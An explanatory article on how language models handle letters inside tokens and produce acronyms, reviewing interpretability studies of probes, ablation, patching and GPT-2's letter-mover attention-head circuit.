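# How language models build words and acronyms from letters

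## What does a language model have to do to write a word from letters?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. It works on chunks of text called tokens. A common word is usually one token, a rarer word is several, and occasionally a token is a single letter. Because most tokens cover more than one letter, spelling is an awkward task for a model. Even so, models fairly often write acronyms, spell words out, and join the initials of several words into a new one. How they do this is a question for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs.

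In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continued it with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model could not recall the acronym from its training text. It had to take the first letters of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" from the prompt and write them in order.

A person would look at the first letter of each word. The model may have no first letter to look at.

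### Tokens hide letters

Before any text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which the tokenizer's designers derive from how often strings of characters occur. If "Digital" is one of these tokens, the model receives a single number for it, and that number doesn't show that the word starts with a D. Barolo gives this as the reason models, until recently, miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

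Most words don't have their first letter as a separate token. For *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, a study of the 12-layer 2019 model GPT-2 Small, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) needed nouns that the tokenizer splits into a capital letter and one remainder, as it splits "Cane" into "C" and "ane". They started with 6,775 common nouns and ended up with 381.

The output has the same problem in reverse. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter acronyms, and García-Carrasco and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer splits only 2,740 of them into three separate letters. The rest, "ABC" among them, contain at least one token longer than a letter. In the Anthropic example all three letters of the answer leave as one token. (Strictly, that token is "dag". The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token, which comes before the N.)

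Different models can split the same word into different tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares tokenizers on "antidisestablishmentarianism" and counts from 4 tokens for Fuyu to 9 for early Llama models. A result about how one model spells a word may therefore not apply to another model that splits the word differently.

### From tokens to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes their design. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that it learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The textbook credits this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,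 Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a "query" vector q from the current position i, and a "key" vector k and a "value" vector v from every position j up to and including i. The match between query and key decides how much each position counts:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, passes the sum through one more matrix and writes the result into the stream. Where a head looks and what it carries back are therefore separate matters, with separate learned weights.

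The other component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, which the textbook calls the feedforward layer). It transforms information within one position and has no access to any other. The D of "Digital" and the A of "Analytics" start out at different positions, so an MLP can't use them together until attention heads have brought them to the same position.

At the last position, the model compares the final vector with every token in the vocabulary and gives each one a score, its logit. Softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities:

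p(token) = exp(u_token) / sum of exp(u) over the whole vocabulary

The softmax exponentiates logits, so adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

The system then picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop helps a model that writes an acronym letter by letter. When GPT-2 has to produce the L of "CKL", the C and the K are already in its input and show how far along it is. For "DAG", the 18-layer model can use only the N and must determine all three letters in one pass.

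### Four steps

It helps to split the task into finding the right words, obtaining the initial of each, keeping the order and choosing the output token.

The model has to select which words to take letters from. The prompt contains "The", which acronyms generally skip, and "National", whose N is already there after the bracket. The relevant attention heads therefore have to attend mostly to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

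Next, the model needs the initial of each word. The embedding of "Digital", or the early layers' output for it, must contain the information that the word starts with D. The model can only have learned this from text in which the same letters appeared in other tokens, since it has no direct access to the letters inside a token. The nouns in the GPT-2 study don't require this step, because their initials are already separate tokens.

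The model has to keep track of the order of the letters. An attention head writes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If heads only added the letters D, A and G into the last position, the result for "DAG" would be the same as for "GAD". Each letter therefore needs some mark of its place, so that D is marked as the first letter and A as the second. A model that writes one letter per token can avoid this problem because it needs only the next letter at each step. The difficult part is then picking out the right word.

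Finally, the model has to use all this to choose one entry from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A network doesn't have to take these steps one at a time. A single attention head could attend to a word and write its initial into the correct slot in one operation, which would cover the first three steps for that letter.

### Three accounts of the last step

When the answer is one token made of several letters, the model might get from the letters to the token in at least three ways.

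1. It represents the whole word first. Some internal activity stands for "DAG" as a unit, and resembles what the model computes when it reads "DAG" in ordinary text. That activity then raises the token's logit.
2. It joins letters in intermediate features. One part of the network responds to D followed by A, say, and not to either letter alone, and this combination pushes up the tokens that match it. No representation of the whole word need exist.
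3. It never joins them. Each letter separately raises the logits of all tokens that fit it, and the token that fits every letter comes out on top.

Under the third account, the model can pick out the right word even though no part of it responds to more than one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the D adds 2 to the logit of every token that starts with D, the A adds 2 to every token with A in second place, and the G adds 2 to every token with G in third place. "DAG" gains 6, "DAB" gains 4 and "GAD" gains 2. If all tokens started with equal logits, "DAG" is now about 7 times as probable as "DAB", 55 times as probable as "GAD" and 400 times as probable as a token that has none of the three letters in the right place.

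Some evidence also supports the first account. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when models receive text as single characters, they rebuild word-level representations internally and work from those. But this finding is about reading, and models might not do the same when they write.

The accounts can also be true together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024, uses two routes to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. One goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin. A model could similarly have a combined "DAG" route and a set of separate letter effects, both contributing to the same logit.

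### Looking inside

In all three accounts the model writes "DAG", so researchers cannot tell from the output which account is correct. They have to examine the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

Researchers often describe a model's internal activity in terms of features. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues extract features with a separately trained network rather than using individual neurons, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as typically doing several unrelated jobs. Researchers label a feature by reading text samples on which it is active and judging what they have in common, so the labels are rough interpretations. They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered the activity of others for a given output.

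A probe is a simpler tool. The researcher records a model's activations for many words, labels each word by whether it begins with D, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on words outside its training set, the activations contain information about whether a word begins with D. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a detailed catalogue of what model activations contain.

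A probe cannot establish that the model uses what the probe finds. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a probe measures whether a property is decodable, which is a correlation, not how the output would change if the property changed. Some of a probe's success may also come from the probe itself rather than the model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an older case in which a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on a control task designed to catch probes that merely memorise.

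Suppose the third account is true, and the last position holds "D first", "A second" and "G third" as separate pieces. A probe for the whole word "DAG" could still succeed there by adding up the pieces itself, even though the model never combined them.

To find out what the model uses, researchers change something and observe the effect. One way is ablation, which removes or neutralises an activation. García-Carrasco and colleagues replace a component's activation with its average over the whole dataset, which removes what is specific to one prompt and keeps the rest. Amnesic probing, a 2021 method, applies the same idea to probes. Elazar and colleagues remove a property from the activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes, using the removal of random directions as a control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* repeats the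 main conclusion of that work, that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the property matters to the task.

Patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. Take the GPT-2 prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be L, and a second prompt with "Tandem" in place of "Lender". If copying an activation from the "Tandem" run into the "Lender" run makes the preference for L collapse, the replaced activation carried something necessary for predicting L. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the L back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that, because of this difference, the two directions are not symmetric.

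Patching and ablation have different effects whenever a model has backups. If three heads each carry enough information about the D to determine the answer, patching any one of them can change the answer, while ablating any one of them does very little. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this formally and shows that, without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle, and a large effect does not prove that a researcher has found *the* mechanism. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, the researcher could conclude little more than that intervening at this location changes the behaviour under the conditions tested.

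Interventions can in principle distinguish the second account from the third. If the letters' contributions simply add, removing the D should lower the logit of "DAG" by the same amount whether or not the A and the G are in place. If some feature activates only when D and A are both present, removing either letter should lower the logit by more than that letter's own contribution, because the joint feature also switches off.

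The measurement has to be in logits, though. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that most patching effects are additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere. With the invented numbers from above and one rival that matches none of the letters, "DAG" has a probability of 99.8% when all three letters are in place, 98.2% without the D, 88.1% without the D and A, and 50% without any of them. Each removal lowered the logit of "DAG" by exactly 2, but the first lowered its probability by less than 2 percentage points and the last by 38. Someone who looked only at the probabilities could easily conclude that the model had joined the letters, when by construction it had not.

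## How does a model know which letters a token contains?

To write "DAG", the 18-layer model needs the D of "Digital". It must have learned in training that this token starts with a D, even though it received the training text only as tokens.

### Learning to spell without seeing letters

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered text to find out how models learn which letters their tokens contain. Their main model, nanoGPT, has 12 layers and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They trained a probe to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, such as "e". Half of the tokens contained the letter, and Sato and Sasano matched the two halves for length because longer tokens contain more letters. A probe that finds no information about the letter should therefore score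 50%. The probe scored 66.7% on nanoGPT and 84.0% on GPT-J, a much larger public model.

A model gets part of this knowledge from how the tokenizer splits text. The usual kind, a byte-pair tokenizer, starts from single characters and joins neighbours according to a ranked list of rules. If the rule that joins b and c ranks above the rule that joins c and d, a space followed by "abcd" may become " a" and "bcd". If the ranking is reversed, it may become " ab" and "cd". Which tokens appear next to each other therefore depends on the letters at their edges, so a model that learns which tokens follow which also learns something about those letters.

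To isolate the effect, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter of the training text with a random one, which left no spelling or meaning to learn. The probe scored 50.0% when each whole word was one token and 58.2% with byte-pair tokens. With a tokenizer whose rules they designed, it scored 62.4%, but the score fell to 50.1% when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

English spelling is another source of information about a token's letters. In a separate run on ordinary text, Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, with any remainder left as a shorter piece, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". This removed the effect of merge rules. For tokens inside a word, such as "erp", the probe scored 80.3%. The preceding piece limits which letters can come next. Tokens that begin a word have no preceding piece, and the probe scored 50.1% on them,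 which is chance.

Meaning and grammar also help a model infer a token's letters. Words that start with "sl" often relate to sliding, and "-ed" and "-ly" mark grammatical roles. When Sato and Sasano used whole words as tokens, the score fell from 61.2% on normal text to 57.3% on text stripped of grammatical and word-forming endings. They also replaced each byte-pair token with a fixed random string, which keeps the grammar but cuts the link between a word's form and its meaning. That lowered the score from 66.7% to 53.8%.

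The web text was not filtered to remove explicit spelling material, such as word lists. Large models have been trained on much more of this material than nanoGPT has, and may depend on it more.

### What the embedding holds

Probing whether a token contains an "e" is a weak test because it ignores the letter's position. For a harder test, Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small character-level network to write out a token's full spelling from its embedding alone. They used 32,000 tokens for training and 1,000 others for testing. The network spelled 31.8% of the test tokens correctly for RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% for GPT2-Medium. Some of this success comes from similar words in the training set, since a network trained on "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed similar and related words from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%. The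 network spelled no tokens correctly from random vectors.

Every embedding is different, so a large enough lookup table could map any set of embeddings to spellings, even random ones. Researchers therefore test a probe on tokens it has not seen, which detects only spelling information that follows a pattern shared across tokens. A model could also memorise the spelling of particular tokens in its later layers, and a probe on the embeddings would miss that.

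Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found signs of such a division of labour. They showed four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, three worked examples such as "hello : h e l l o", then asked them to spell a single token of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without error, and Amber only 58.86%, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because each model was tested on tokens from its own vocabulary. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later ones.

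Hiraoka and Inui then trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters. The probes predicted the first letter from the embedding with over 80% accuracy in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy fell with each later letter. Even the first letter was hard to predict in Amber, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is by far the smallest. Amber still writes first letters correctly, so its later layers must be able to derive them from the token's identity.

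To see where the later letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui applied the probe at successive layers, at the position just before each letter. For the k of "token", that is the position of the "o" in "token : t o". Accuracy rose in the early layers, dropped, and then jumped about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, the jump occurs in the layer that attends most to the token being spelled. Hiraoka and Inui also switched off the 100 neurons in LLaMA3-8B with the most influence on each letter. This did little damage to the model's spelling of the first two letters but considerably more from the third on, which is some causal evidence that the model produces early and late letters differently.

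### Stored with the word or produced on request

A model might always keep a word's last letter with the word, or it might work the letter out only when asked. Finding the last letter of "cat" with a probe just before the model answers a question about it doesn't show which is true. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by training the same kind of linear probe at two places in 16 open-weight models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One was the word's own tokens in a sentence without a question about its letters, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' The other was the final token of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'.

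They mostly report accuracy above a "word-only floor", the best score of simple predictors that are given the word's length and which letters it contains, but not their order. These predictors get the first letter right for 46% of the words and the last letter right for 55%, presumably because a word containing an e and a d often ends in "-ed". A probe's 55% accuracy on last letters is therefore not evidence of information about letter order.

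Measuring from the floor changes some conclusions. With three unrelated sentences before the word and no question, the final position appears to keep half of the last-letter signal if the baseline is always guessing the most common letter, but it keeps none when measured from the floor. In the first version of the letter-counting task, the probe beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models. High counts came mostly from long words, so word length alone predicted much of the answer.

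At the word's own tokens, the probe scored above the floor in all 16 models. It identified first letters about 97% of the time, 51 percentage points above the floor, and last letters 31 points above it. About 70% of this stored signal is already in the embedding. The share is 73% for last letters but only 53–56% for first letters, where intermediate layers add the rest. Larger models don't reliably store more.

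At the answer position, the question makes letters more readable at two depths. The first is a bump around 10% of the way through the model, which is similar in small and large models. The second is a rise in the second half of the network, which is larger in bigger models. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter is less readable at the answer position than at the word (26 points above the floor against 31). In phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it is more readable at the answer position (43 against 34). For last letters, about 70% of the question's effect appears only if the prompt asks for the last letter. Asking about some other property of the word's letters contributes 8%.

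Acharya and colleagues leave open what the late signal is. The model may combine information from several tokens, compute something new, or convert information it already has into a form that a linear probe can read. They also mention that the signal may only reflect the answer the model is about to give. A model that is about to write "t" must hold something that favours "t", and a probe will find it. Larger models answer correctly more often, so this signal would grow with size even if they knew no more about spelling. The jump that Hiraoka and Inui found may have the same explanation.

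### How far the two studies disagree

Hiraoka and Inui title one section "Embeddings do not Know Characters", while Acharya and colleagues locate most of the stored letter information in the embedding, but the two groups measured different things.

| | Hiraoka and Inui | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | single tokens of five or more letters | words of 3–9 letters, some of them several tokens |
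| Letters | first to fifth | first and last, among other properties |
| Probe | three-layer network | linear |
| Kept out of training | the test tokens | the test words, but not their pieces |
| Where they read the later layers | just before each letter of the answer | at the word and at the answer |
| Baseline | none that uses the word | length and unordered letters |

The two studies nearly agree on first letters. Acharya and colleagues' linear probe on the embeddings is roughly 73–75% accurate after adding the baseline back to their figures, while Hiraoka and Inui's more flexible probe is "over 80%" accurate. Later layers fill the remaining gap in both cases.

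The conflict over the other letters is smaller than it seems, because the last letter of a word, unlike most later letters, touches the next token. Sato and Sasano's study gives a reason why that matters. In their run with random letters and known merge rules, the probe detected the third and final letter of word-initial tokens 90.6% of the time and the middle letter 54.4%. An embedding could easily encode the end of a word well but its middle poorly.

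The two studies also agree on deeper layers. The jump 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B's layers occurs at the position where the model writes its answer, so it is comparable to the newer study's results at the answer position, not at the word. Both studies find an early peak and a later rise at the answer position.

Results with linear probes still conflict. Hiraoka and Inui switched to a three-layer probe because a linear one couldn't extract letters from the embeddings at all, yet Acharya and colleagues used a linear probe successfully. Tokens shared between training and test words may explain part of the difference. If "ing" ends both a training word and a test word, the probe only has to recognise that token to identify the final g. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that splitting the data by token would settle it. Leading spaces might also matter. Hiraoka and Inui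 used only tokens that begin with a space, while the words in Acharya and colleagues' study follow a quotation mark. Among tokens of up to three letters, Sato and Sasano found more letter information in those without a space (86.2% against 75.3%). Nobody has tested whether leading spaces account for the conflicting probe results.

### What models can do with the letters

A model can have letter information and still fail to use it. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, built the spelling of each token into its embedding. In a model of roughly 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%, so the model still got most answers wrong. It scored zero at reversing words both with and without the added spelling.

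Benchmarks of character tasks show the same unevenness. CUTE, a 2024 test by Edman and colleagues, covers spelling and edits such as swapping two letters. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of same-size models, one reading ordinary tokens and the other single bytes. At 3 billion parameters, the token model scored 81.8% on spelling, 31.5% on inserting a letter and 18% on swapping, while the byte model scored at least 99.8% on all three. This is fairly direct evidence that tokens are the obstacle, at least at that size.

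*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on counting letters and finding their positions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 70.73%, and the average was 50.33%. Across all models, accuracy was 77% for counting a letter, but 44% for finding its first occurrence and 32% for finding its last. Models were also less reliable at finding a letter in a longer token.

Newer models have largely solved the simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B. The larger ones mostly scored 90% or more when asked whether a string contains a given letter, how long it is and whether it is a palindrome. But the best model was right just 6.75% of the time when it had to extract a passage from a text of several hundred words, given only the positions of the passage's first and last characters. Where results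 for English words and random strings clearly differed, the random strings were nearly always easier. The tokenizer cuts an unfamiliar string such as "xqfb" into smaller pieces, so more of its letters are visible to the model.

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that models that reason in text before they answer get around this problem by first writing the token out letter by letter, which makes each letter a separate token. One task was to rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes, including backspaces. GPT-5 got 100% and DeepSeek-R1 94%, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason first, got 0%. DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens per problem on the keystroke tasks, compared with about 21 for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning models still do worse than people on some tasks. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,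 on a range of token-level tasks and found that humans did much better.

Counting scores are a poor measure of letter knowledge because models can lose count even when no letters are hidden inside longer tokens. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count identical items, such as a's separated by commas. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 items. A model can also give a wrong count after encoding the right one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta et al., 2026) traces letter-counting errors to the last MLPs, which suppress a count that earlier layers had encoded.

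### Why first letters are the easy case

An acronym needs only initials, not these harder skills. Models write first letters more accurately than later ones. Acharya and colleagues also found that a question in the prompt made much less difference to how well the probe could read the first letter than the last. At the end of the sentence, the probe could read the first letter about 89% of the time without the question and 99% of the time with it.

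It's less clear why models know first letters so well. The spelling information that comes from the tokenizer doesn't favour them. In the run with random letters and known merge rules, the probe scored 49.8% on the first letter of word-initial tokens, its worst result for any position. It also scored at chance on word-initial tokens when real English was cut into groups of three characters. Models must learn first letters from something else in ordinary text. Obvious candidates are acronyms next to their full names, alphabetical lists and initials in people's names, but no one has run the training experiment that would test this. The first letter is also easier to name because it needs no counting, while naming the fourth requires a model to represent positions inside the token.

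For "DAG", this means the D is probably available at the position of "Digital" before anything in the text indicates that an acronym will follow. Apart from a rescaling step, an attention head moves a linear function of the vector at one position to another. So if a linear probe can read the initial at the word's position, a head can in principle copy it to the last position without an MLP. A head in a middle layer would have more of the first-letter signal to copy than one at the very start, because nearly half of the stored signal arrives after the embedding.

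Letters inside a word should be harder for a model to identify than its first letter. To form "XML" from "Extensible Markup Language", a model that had never seen the acronym would have to take the X from the second position in "Extensible", and embeddings contain less information about that letter than about the first.

These inferences are somewhat uncertain. Both probing studies used lowercase words, but " Digital", with a leading space and a capital, is a different token from "digital". Rabe and colleagues count 11 tokens for variants of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, and a model has to learn the spelling of each. Even if a probe can read a word's first letter, the model may not use that information, and a feature labelled "starts with D" may not be active on the word.

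## How does GPT-2 write an acronym one letter at a time?

GPT-2 Small writes an acronym such as "WVZ" as three tokens, one per letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for the model's circuit for this task, meaning the small part of the network mainly responsible for performing it. To their knowledge, theirs was the first circuit study of an output longer than one token.

### The prompts and the score

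The researchers wrote 800 prompts that follow the same pattern. In the prompt "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ", the tokenizer splits the name into "The", " W", "reck", " V", "ibe", " Z" and "ipper". The bracket and the three letters of the acronym follow. Every prompt has the same kind of token at each position, so the researchers could copy an activation from one prompt into the matching position of another.

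The words came from the 381 nouns with a separate initial. From the 2,740 acronyms with three separate letters, the researchers dropped those containing Q, U or X, since few common nouns start with these letters, and kept 1,154. (The paper later gives the number as 152.) For each prompt, they drew an acronym and a random noun for each of its letters. The resulting names are nonsense, so GPT-2 is very unlikely to have memorised their acronyms. Made-up words, each a capital letter plus one to three random lower-case tokens, gave the same results.

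The score compares the correct letter with its strongest rival among the capitals:

logit difference = logit(correct letter) − highest logit of any other capital letter

The logit difference between the correct letter and its rival averaged 2.22 over all prompts and all three letters. If those two letters were the only options, the odds on the correct one would be e^2.22 ≈ 9.2 to 1, or 90.2%. The paper calls this 90.2% a "probability difference", but the rival would have the other 9.8%, so the difference is about 80 percentage points. The 90.2% also isn't the share of letters that GPT-2 gets right. For the third letter, that share happens to be nearly the same, about 90.6%, as calculated from a later paper, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*.

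### Three ways to corrupt a prompt

To find the components involved, García-Carrasco and colleagues patched activations from corrupted prompts into normal runs, one location at a time, and looked for falls in the score. They used three corruptions. For the L in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", these were:

| What changes | Corrupted prompt | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| the current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | falls by up to 5 |
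| the earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | falls much less, through many heads |
| the letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | falls more than for the earlier words |

Changing the current word shows how the L moves through the model. In the early layers, patching the " L" of "Lender" lowers the score. From layer 8 on (the ninth of twelve, since numbering starts at 0), patching the last position, here the K, lowers it instead. Some components in these layers must therefore carry the letter from the word to the position where the model chooses its next token. A fall of 5 exceeds the average score, probably because the patch both removes the L and supplies the T of "Tandem".

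The researchers then patched individual components. Patching single MLPs made little difference, as they had expected, because only attention heads can move information between positions. Four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11, 10.10, 9.9 and 11.4, where 8.11 means head 11 in layer 8. The researchers called them letter mover heads. From the last position, head 8.11 attends mostly to the initial of the word whose letter comes next. The other three do the same less cleanly, and 9.9 and 10.10 also attend a good deal to the rest of the previous word, such as the "nee" of "Knee".

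Changing the earlier words revealed a weaker route. Information about the K of "Knee" first moves to the L of "Lender", mainly through heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11. These are "fuzzy previous-token heads", which attend to the last few tokens rather than only the one before. A strict previous-token head would need two steps here because "nee" comes between the two capitals. Heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10, two of which are also letter movers, then carry the information to the last position.

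### The last letter as a pointer

The third corruption changed "CK" to "BJ" and left the words alone. The score fell considerably whichever layer the researchers patched at the last position. GPT-2 therefore uses the K it has just written when it writes the L, although the K contains no information about the L. The K marks how far the model has got through the name.

García-Carrasco and colleagues interpret the two weaker results as signs that the model can get the previous initial in two ways. It can use the letter it has just written, which is easy, or work from the words, which takes several heads.

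The two paths might instead be two halves of one mechanism. A K at the last position helps find "Lender" only if something marks "Lender" as the word after the K, and the previous-token heads could supply that mark. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, found this arrangement in a much smaller model that predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation. Two heads in sequence pass an argument's name to the argument after it. The first of these heads also copies the last name in the documentation to the final position. Heads in the last layer use this information to find the argument that follows that name, and copy it.

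GPT-2 can't rely only on this kind of matching, because changing "Knee" to "Icy" destroys the match but does much less harm than changing the written K. GPT-2 might also count the letters written so far, taking the third word after two letters. But "BJ" has as many letters as "CK", so counting alone doesn't explain why that change hurts. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that their model both matched and counted, even though either method would have been enough. GPT-2 may well do both too, but the acronym study did not separate them.

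The "BJ" result is also a little ambiguous, because "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ" no longer looks like a name followed by its acronym. Part of the fall could come from the model being less likely to write an initial next at all. The score only compares capital letters with each other, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### What the letter movers copy

A head that attends to " L" might write anything. To find out what the letter movers write, García-Carrasco and colleagues went to the weights and used no prompts. They took the embedding of each capital letter, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head copies (its OV matrix), and compared the result with every capital letter in the output vocabulary:

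effect on output letters = embedding × OV matrix × output matrix

If a head copies letters, each letter should raise its own logit most, which gives a diagonal in a 26-by-26 grid. With the four heads added together, capitals with a leading space produced a clear diagonal. The heads turn " L", as it occurs in the name, into "L", as it occurs in the acronym. These tokens have different embeddings, so the heads translate between them rather than simply passing a vector along.

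The diagonal was faint only for head 8.11, even though this head has the largest effect of the four in another test. This may be because the calculation uses raw embeddings, whereas the real head reads vectors that eight earlier layers have changed. On real prompts, the more 8.11 attended to an initial, the more its output raised that letter's logit, which supports the copying account for this head.

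The same heads do other work in GPT-2. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues examined how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the circuit for this task, head 9.9 is one of the "name movers" that copy the name, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) lists 10.10 among the backup name movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also lists 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8 in this circuit, and 8.11 in one that picks out a year from a sentence. "Letter mover" therefore describes what these heads do on acronym prompts, but at least some of them are more general copying heads, and GPT-2 probably has little machinery specific to acronyms.

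### Finding the first word

When GPT-2 writes the first letter, the last token is the bracket, so there is no earlier letter to indicate which capital to copy. The letter movers have to attend to the first of the three capitals, which requires some information about position.

The letter movers seem to get little of their information about position from positional embeddings, the learned vectors that GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its place. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped these vectors between the initials of the first and third words, the letter movers' attention hardly changed.

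They then tested an idea that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed for their smaller model. The input begins with a special start-of-text token, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions (the causal mask). A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a token further along has more tokens to divide its attention among and tends to give less to the start-of-text token. If a head spread its attention evenly, the start-of-text token would get 1/3 of it from the first initial, 1/5 from the second and 1/7 from the third. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but the trend is similar. The start-of-text token has nothing before it, so a head always copies the same vector from it. Later layers can use the amount of that vector at an initial to estimate roughly how far along the initial is.

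The researchers swapped these attention weights between the first and third initials, first for each head in the model separately and then for all heads whose swap had reduced the score by at least 1%. This changes only two numbers per head, but it strongly affected where head 8.11 attended for the first letter. When they also swapped the positional embeddings, the head on average picked out the third word's initial instead of the first word's. The effect was smaller for the second and third letters, where a written letter is available.

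Swapping neighbouring initials had almost no effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that neighbours are too close together for the swap to matter. The even-attention figures are consistent with this, since the first and third initials differ by 0.19, while the first and second differ by 0.13 and the second and third by 0.06. The signal seems strong enough to distinguish the beginning of a name from its end, but perhaps not to pick out the middle word.

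Work on other transformers supports a limited role for this mechanism. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reviews why the causal mask can supply position. Shuffling the other tokens can change what a position computes if the model has the mask, but not if it has neither the mask nor positional encodings. However, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that models with only the mask could learn a preference for the beginning of a sequence but not for the end, while models with positional encodings learned both. A preference for the beginning is enough to write the first letter of an acronym.

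### One acronym in three passes

For "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", the findings combine as follows.

1. The last token is the bracket. Start-of-text attention has left a rough mark of position on each initial, and the letter movers attend mostly to " W". They raise the logit of "W", and GPT-2 writes it.
2. The last token is now "W". It directs the letter movers to " V", probably with help from the previous-token heads, which have left information about the W of "Wreck" on the initial of "Vibe". GPT-2 writes "V".
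3. The last token is "V", and the letter movers attend to " Z". The model tends to be more confident by this point, with two letters of the acronym as context, and patching the heads does more damage here than at the first letter.

GPT-2's internal activity on the name's words stays the same from one pass to the next, because the causal mask prevents later letters from affecting them. Only the last position is new each time. The marks on " V" and " Z" are therefore already in place when GPT-2 writes the "W".

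### How much of the network is enough?

The full circuit consists of eight of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads: the four letter movers, the three previous-token heads, and 5.8, which links the two groups. To test whether these eight suffice, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset, then restored the circuit's heads one by one. With no head restored, the score was negative. Restoring 8.11 alone raised the third letter's score from about −1 to about 2. With all eight restored, the model matched or slightly exceeded its normal performance.

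This doesn't mean that eight heads could do the task by themselves. All 800 prompts follow one pattern, so a head's average over them still contains whatever the prompts have in common, including where each word begins. Heads outside the circuit can therefore still supply position through their averages.

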